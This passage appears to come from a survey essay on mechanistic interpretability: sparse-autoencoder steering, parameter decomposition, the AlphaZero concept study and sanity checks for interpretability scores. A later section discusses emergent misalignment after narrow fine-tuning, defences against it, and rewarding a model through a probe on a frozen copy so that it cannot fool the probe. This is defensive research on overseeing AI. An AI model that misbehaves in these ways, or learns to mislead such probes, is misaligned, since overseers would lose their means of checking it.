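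To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs so that a classifier mislabelled them, then kept the wrong labels. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog was now labelled a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to people, but the network went on to classify unaltered photographs far better than chance. It had learned about cats from patterns people couldn't see, so those patterns must also be a sign of cats in ordinary photographs. They called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

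An explanation of such a classifier in terms of ears and whiskers would be easy to read, but it would omit patterns that help determine the answer. When Ilyas and colleagues removed most of these patterns from a training set, networks trained on it were harder to fool. How well a network's features match human ones therefore depends partly on its training.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

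People cannot learn to see non-robust features, but they may be able to learn other unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

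Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen continuation with a rejected one, and looked for a direction v that separates them:

make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, while v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁ works like an SAE's sparsity penalty and favours directions that involve few neurons. The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

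They then filtered the candidates twice. The first filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned the concept faster than from random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter checked whether a concept's direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from those on human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

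In the study, four grandmasters who have each won a world title first tried to solve puzzles. Each grandmaster was tested on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

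| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made a later sacrifice of White's queen work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of four afterwards. But Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, and said it was not clear exactly what its puzzles had in common.

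This suggests people can learn to use a concept that nobody can yet state in words. Such a concept would not be a human-interpretable feature in the usual sense, but it is not beyond human understanding.

The evidence is limited, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the training may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The concepts were also the ones most likely to be teachable, since they had already passed a test of teachability. The 97.6% of candidates that failed that test are not a measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding, because many may have been noise or may have applied to only one position.

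### New words for machine concepts

If a network's concepts differ from ours, labelling them with existing words can hide the difference. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers found and named in 2017. Its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but the name encourages people to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

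Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue against replacing new words with long descriptions in ordinary language, which they say would be like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Short words also combine with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

They have since tested the idea with other colleagues in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word, leaving all the model's weights unchanged. The training examples paired requests that used the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with answers of the intended kind, such as very short or flattering ones. Across seven concepts, using the word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal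 answers and the examples.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. To test each description, they replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The model's longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while its best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly, but people don't take it to mean "brief". Researchers who use one language model to describe a concept and another to check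 the description could therefore accept a word that works on both models but misleads human readers.

These experiments mostly show that people can teach a model a word for a concept humans already have, such as brevity or flattery. Teaching people a model's concepts is harder, and the grandmaster study is still the better evidence that it can be done.

### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

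Even if a network's concepts are few and familiar, an SAE might miss them, because it learns only to reconstruct activations and receives no information about how later layers use them. Activations contain the structure of the data as well as that of the network's computation.

For example, a network might receive people's heights and weights and process the two separately. Tall people tend to be heavier, so the two numbers rise and fall together in the activations. An SAE could learn a latent for "tall and heavy", and researchers could name it accurately, even though nothing in the network uses the combination.

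The sparsity penalty can make this worse. Take a network that sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape independently. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length one, all at right angles. An SAE could rebuild the activation for a blue square with a "blue" latent and a "square" latent, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it could use one "blue square" latent with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the second. The SAE ends up with four latents that are easy to name, but none matches a variable the network uses.

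Some structure in the activations is also a by-product of how a network calculates. If ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, the next layer may use only one combination of them. The other nine independent directions have no effect on the output, but an SAE trained on the ten neurons cannot distinguish them from the one that does.

These examples show that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and have clearly labelled features, yet still give a wrong account of the network. They don't show how often this happens in real SAEs. One remedy is to give the method information about later layers. Another is to decompose the weights, which perform the computation, instead of the activations.

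### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three criteria for a good split:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

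Each criterion rules out a trivial answer. Treating the whole network as one component would be faithful and minimal, but not simple. If every weight were its own component, the result would be faithful and simple, but each input would use a huge number of components, so it would not be minimal. Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in interpretability. It requires only that the components add up to the network's weights, and components that do so can still be a poor guide to how the network uses those weights.

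The latest version of the method, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds a test for that. It writes each grid of weights W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far an activation extends along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. The model's output should stay the same when the researchers remove the other pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination. They can't try every combination, so the training procedure searches for the removals that change the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

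Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be a weaker test. If two pieces cancel each other out, the output stays the same when both are removed but changes when only one is. A lookup table with a separate made-up component for every input would also pass the weaker test. It would fail the stricter one, because the components for other inputs would interfere and spoil the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needed 205 for an average token. When they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. In comparable activation-based methods, including transcoders, which imitate what a layer does, the number of latents in use grew roughly with the number available. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network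 rather than the researcher's settings.

Many of the pieces have recognisable meanings. One responds to forms of "to be", another to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the one passage in a set that did not activate a given piece. When they set aside weak activity, the model did about as well as with ordinary transcoders. The pieces were therefore about as easy to recognise as transcoder units, even though they were chosen for their role in the computation rather than to imitate activations. This counts against the idea that a network's own units must be unrecognisable to us, at least in a small model.

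The units did not always match the ones researchers had been naming. Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token, which researchers call a "previous token head". In this model, one pair of pieces produced that behaviour across several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

When Bushnaq and colleagues left only the needed pieces fully in place, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8–27% of its training, depending on how they removed the rest. They also searched for removals that would damage the model. After 20 steps, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps by 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces are essential. They do not know how much resistance to such searches is enough.

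One of their examples bears directly on the argument about short descriptions. They traced how the model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >". An account with 14 pieces gave the right prediction when they removed everything else completely, but it failed under the stricter test. For a nearly identical prediction, closing the bracket straight after "u", the stricter test left 162 pieces. The short account identified some of the main pathways, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the whole explanation.

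Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects nearby but more elsewhere. The researchers admit they chose an unusually favourable case. By a practical standard like that of Nanda's team, fine-tuning is the better method here unless examples are scarce.

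The announcement of the work, carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. This remains a forecast, because the demonstration used a model far smaller than Gemma-2-2B. Working with weights also does not remove the need for human concepts. A classifier that separates A from B might be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and researchers cannot tell which from the weights alone. They still have to look at the inputs that activate a piece and decide what to call it.

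### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a general reason to expect networks to use concepts like ours. It holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, and that many different kinds of learner will find them. A gas contains many molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on anything at a distance. Similarly, anyone who knows that something is a tree can predict much else about it, so representing trees helps any system predict the world well.

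Lillicrap and Kording consider the same comparison with a gas and reject it for brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime's experience. Both sides could be partly right. A network might represent "balloon" because the structure of the world makes that concept a natural one, and also store thousands of facts about balloons that no summary captures.

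AlphaZero provides evidence of shared concepts as well as foreign ones. It trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) nevertheless reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. A second method, which did not start from a list of human concepts, also found several factors that people could interpret. Chess players and AlphaZero seem to have arrived at some of the same ideas because those ideas are useful in chess. The probes do not show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on these concepts, or how much else it represents.

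Some evidence also suggests that different networks come to resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared which inputs networks represent as similar. They found that language models that predict text better tend to agree more with vision models, although the two kinds learn from different data. The agreement was still low, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

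Networks can converge on concepts that are foreign to people. For example, "lack" meant "brief" to two models. Ilyas and colleagues also found that different classifiers tend to pick up similar non-robust features, which helps to explain why an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, since a superhuman system can by definition do things that people do not yet know how to do. The grandmaster study is a better reply to this concern than the evidence of convergence, because it suggests that people can learn concepts that are foreign to them at first.

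### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

These disagreements matter less if people could eventually learn the concepts that networks use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines "alien concepts" as those that affect a model's behaviour and that people could not understand even with effort and good explanations. An unfamiliar chess idea that a grandmaster can learn from examples is not alien by this definition.

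The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the way any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. People might likewise be able to follow any explanation if they had enough time, good notes and the right tools.

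Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They leave the class of systems undefined, and ask others to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it. But they think interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if the weak form is false.

The arguments challenge the principle to different degrees. Non-robust features are the best candidates for alien concepts, because people cannot learn to see them in a photograph. People can still detect them with instruments and describe what they do. The argument from size works without alien concepts, because a network could have too many parts for anyone to learn even if each part were learnable.

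That matters for oversight because the principle assumes ample time, but the assessment before Mythos Preview's internal release lasted a day. The word "most" in the weak form is also a problem if the exceptions include the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Amodei's programme, unlike ARC's, needs the more specific assumption that auditors can learn the concepts behind dangerous behaviour with the resources they have.

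## Whether the features people can name are the ones that control output

An auditor with a good label for every latent in a network might still not know what would happen if someone raised or lowered those latents. Anthropic found, for example, that strengthening a latent for unsafe code in Mythos Preview made the model refuse to continue. Other researchers have tried to measure how often labels mislead people about the effect of changing a latent.

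### Detecting a concept and producing it

A latent's label comes from the inputs that activate it, whereas the effect of steering with it depends on how later layers use its decoder direction. The label and the effect can easily differ, because a latent that detects one word may serve to predict the next word, which is usually different.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent that is active on the word "primary". When they sharply increased its activation, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who knew only the latent's label would have expected text about primary things.

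To find out how common this is, they gave each latent an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens the latent would promote most if nothing came between it and the output. They found these tokens by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation into a prediction.

input score = share of the tokens that most activate the latent that are also on the list

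output score = P after raising the latent − P before

where P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The rank and probability are those of the listed token to which the model assigns the highest probability after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Another latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

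Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted a word that goes with the detected one. For example, raising a latent for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

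These scores measure only effects on particular words. A latent that made a model more cautious without favouring any particular set of 20 tokens would score low on both, even if its effect were large. The method used to produce the list is also better suited to late layers, where little processing remains before the output, so it may exaggerate the difference between early and late layers. Still, the results show that among latents tied to particular words, the ones that detect a word are mostly not the ones that produce it.

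### AxBench

A test of steering also has to check that the text still makes sense. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of published SAE latents. For each concept, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean:

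score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, which is what a model gets if it writes only "hair".

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that the method gives a higher value to a random text with the concept than to a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

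| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

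In the two SAE rows, choosing latents by how well they separate labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse. The probe was close to the best method at detection and one of the worst at steering, so the problem is not limited to SAEs. A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at steering output towards it, unless training aims at both, as it does in ReFT-r1.

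Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor result in this comparison partly reflects the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Prompting also has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered latents with the scores Wu and colleagues had published, which were much lower than their own unfiltered scores. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and the other methods include all concepts. The output score is therefore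 useful for discarding latents that won't steer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to control a concept whose latent was discarded.

### Better labels

If the automatic labels are part of the problem, better labels should predict effects more reliably. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) tested this with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They then removed latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and labelled each latent with its matching tag.

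On several forums, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. More surprisingly, steering got only modestly worse when latents were chosen purely by the inputs that activated them, without the output score, so for these latents the label did largely predict the effect.

This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who conclude that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to whether it will steer. The most likely explanation is that the two groups studied different kinds of latent. A latent that is active throughout a discussion of baseball may represent the topic, which a model needs both to follow the discussion and to continue it, whereas one that is active only on the word "primary" doesn't serve both purposes. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches for fairly common topics and tuned the steering strength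 separately for each latent. Their chosen latents steered better than randomly chosen ones even with the old automatic labels, so part of the improvement came from the choice of latents rather than the wording of the labels.

Later work still finds a gap between detecting a concept and controlling output. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents looked for latents matching given concepts. Several agents found latents that separated texts by concept almost perfectly, but very few of those latents steered output reliably. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining a latent with similar ones than from statistical selection alone. If that result holds, a single latent may be only part of the direction a network uses for a concept, even when its label is right.

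### A comparison of 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged the automated interpretability scores of 100 latents and compared the result with the SAE's average steering score on AxBench.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the more interpretable SAE is also the better one for steering. The correlation is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and the correlation was 0.298, so about 65% of the pairs agreed. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 latents active per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

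Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no useful effect were hiding a stronger relationship, so they devised a way to pick out the influential ones. They give the model the prompt "From my experience,", multiply one latent's value by ten, and measure the change in the model's confidence about the next token:

change = log(probability of the top token before) − log(probability of the top token after)

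If the most likely token had a probability of 0.2 before and 0.8 after, the change is about −1.39. They rank latents by the absolute size of this change, test several groups from the top of the ranking, and keep the group that steers best for that SAE.

| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
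| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The reported average gain over selection by output score is 52.52%, although the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Some of the gain may also come from choosing the best group after seeing how each performed. Still, all three models improved a good deal over no selection, and the measure depends only on how strongly a latent affects the next token, not on its label.

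After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective latents, interpretability is at best irrelevant. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because the correlation is with each SAE's percentage *gain* from selection, not with how well the SAE steers afterwards. An SAE that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage gain, so the more interpretable SAEs could gain less and still steer better afterwards. The result shows only that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection.

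The study also compares whole SAEs, whereas an auditor has to choose among the latents within one SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared 300 latents in an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its success at steering was 0.060, which could easily be due to chance.

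Jedryszek and Crook then trained a second SAE with an extra penalty on large weights. The correlation rose to 0.144 and the steering success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, while the average interpretability score hardly changed. The gap between labels and effects therefore depends partly on how researchers train the SAE. But a correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2% of the variation between latents. The penalty also eliminated roughly 90% of the latents. Of the 300 sampled from the rest, 115 had no valid description, so the higher success rate applies only to the latents that could be described.

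### Coffee and coffins

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with a public SAE for each of its 32 layers. They looked at individual cases, which can show how labels go wrong when averages do not.

The researchers' best example worked as Anthropic's account would predict. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but it wrote about coffee when the researchers raised the latent. When they lowered it, the model no longer named coffee as the Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast. More abstract latents, such as one for regret and sadness and another for hypothetical phrases like "would have", also did what their labels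 suggested.

A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues reduced its activation and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model normally wrote "coffin" in response, but with the latent reduced it used other words, such as "casket". A latent labelled as about Morocco was similarly active on "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals".

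The coffin case is a failure of labelling. The latent's activity matched its effect, and a more accurate label, such as "words containing 'coff'", would have predicted both. Other cases are closer to a real mismatch between activity and effect. A slight increase in a latent for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon", but when the researchers raised it and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at every strength they tried.

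The results generally depended heavily on steering strength. A latent for coffee's effects on health made the model choose coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was starting to break down. The coffee latent in layer 18 needed a strength of only 2, while the one for hypothetical phrases needed 15. Steering worked best in the middle layers, since it tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and have little effect in late ones.

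Labels were also a poor guide to which latent to use. Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. The researchers wrote ten phrases to fit each label, but the matching latent was the most active one for only two of the five sets. Across the network, three latents had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in what activated them and in how they affected the output.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that AI safety should prioritize reliably predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internals. They compare this to drug approval, where regulators ask for evidence of benefits and side effects but not for a full account of how the drug works. On this approach, researchers would ask what changing a feature does, and how reliably they can predict the effect, before asking what the feature represents.

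The study's evidence is a small collection of examples, which the researchers say they lacked the resources to make representative. Each steering example shows a single continuation, so the change from baseball to soccer could be chance. The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning in a method meant for safety-critical use. This is a fair warning against trusting untested labels, but the examples cannot be used to estimate what share of labels are wrong. The comparison with drugs is also limited. A drug trial is informative because future patients resemble the people in it, whereas those who want to understand a model's internals often worry about situations unlike any test.

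### Using labels to change what a model learns

There is also evidence that interpreted directions can have the effects people expect, as some of the latents in Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 did. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) provides an example from a driving model. Researchers edited road images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE latents responded. They then raised the same latents directly and measured the braking. Latents that responded more strongly to the edits also tended to increase braking more. This may be an unusually easy case, because a red light has one obvious consequence for a driver, while a mention of coffee can be followed by many kinds of text.

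A harder test is whether labels can predict what a model will learn from its training data. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which leaves the training data unchanged. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations that seem to represent the unwanted concept, then remove them during fine-tuning so that the model has to learn the task without them.

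The method changed how models generalised, so they could learn the narrow task with less of the broader misbehaviour. This is better evidence for interpretation than most steering experiments provide, because researchers choose the directions by their apparent meaning and the effect appears in the model's behaviour on other subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method also gives a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment than stopping training early. But the method requires new interpretability work for each model, and stopping early is a strong alternative, since models had on average learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared.

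Researchers can also benefit from SAE latents without relying on their labels. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that compares a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, automatically picks out a few latents that help cause the misalignment, and blocks them when the training is repeated. Other defences do not use the model's internals, and one of these did best overall in a comparison of five by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. It mixes in ordinary training examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. The comparison included steering with a direction for an "evil" personality during training, but not concept ablation, so it does not show whether ablation would have done better.

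Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use interpretation throughout training. It calls this "intentional design" and sets it out in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). The essay's example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts would get better at maths and would also start to talk like a pirate. Each training step follows a gradient, which indicates how to change the model so that it predicts the text better. Goodfire splits the gradient into contributions from SAE latents:

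contribution of a latent = average over tokens of (latent's value × (decoder direction · gradient))

Someone could then read the labels of the latents that contribute most and choose to keep what the model would learn about maths but not the pirate talk. Goodfire imagines a language model making these choices for every training example, guided by a written set of principles.

Goodfire warns that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient eventually fails, because the model learns another way to represent whatever the data reward. It says other algorithms avoid this problem and names concept ablation fine-tuning as one of its inspirations, but the essay does not explain how those algorithms work. A latent's meaning or effect can also drift as training changes the model, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

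In Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal features to reward it for making fewer false claims. They read the features with a probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not earn rewards by changing its own activations to mislead the probe. Goodfire reports that false claims became less common and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This shows that a probe for a concept people chose in advance can guide training and remain useful for monitoring. But the researchers trained the probe to recognise false claims, so the experiment did not test whether the automatic label of an SAE latent, like those in the pirate example, can predict what a model will learn.

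## Whether interpretability scores show what a network has learned

Researchers often treat a high automated interpretability score as a sign that the SAE has found something the network learned, rather than just latents that are easy to describe. They can check this by calculating the score for an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing. If the score is still high, it must come from something else, such as the structure of the text or the SAE's own training.

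### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on language models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, which removed what the models had learned. They then trained SAEs on the activations of the trained and random versions and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, they marked tokens in new passages and asked the language model whether the latent was active on those tokens.

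In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control to check that low scores were possible. They gave the trained model a new random list of numbers every time a token appeared, so "coffee" never had the same list twice. The scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that high scores can come from the words in the input. A random network still receives the same list of numbers whenever "coffee" appears, so a sparse autoencoder can learn a latent that is active on that word. "The word coffee" then accurately describes the latent, even though the network has learned nothing about coffee.

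Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In the trained networks, activity was spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represented topics or ideas. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained networks that the interpretability score did not reflect. But a wide spread doesn't prove that latents are meaningful either, since spread was also high in the control.

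Interpretability scores do sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the smallest model Heap and colleagues tested, random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because most words are rare and each has a meaning, so the input already has the sparse structure SAEs look for. In chess, a useful idea such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not be rare.

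### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They worked mainly with a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
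- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts out random and can turn only so far. Its similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above, where 1 means the same direction.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the threshold for activity and the directions.

To produce the interpretability score, a language model read a latent's description and judged whether the latent was active in each of 100 passages. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87.

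They also ran two tests from *SAEBench*. The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, then measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. The causal editing test swaps in latent values from another word, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

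| SAE | Variation in activations rebuilt | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. At least one baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on each test, but no baseline comes close on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder nearly matches it on interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per test across two models and three layers, with three training runs for each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 probing comparisons and 20 of the 30 editing comparisons. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one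 would expect if these tests measured how well an SAE had learned the network's features.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that. At a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the near-ties there show only that none of the edits worked.

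The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction found in training. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tested a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score was 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. So the decoder's good results do not depend much on this room for learning.

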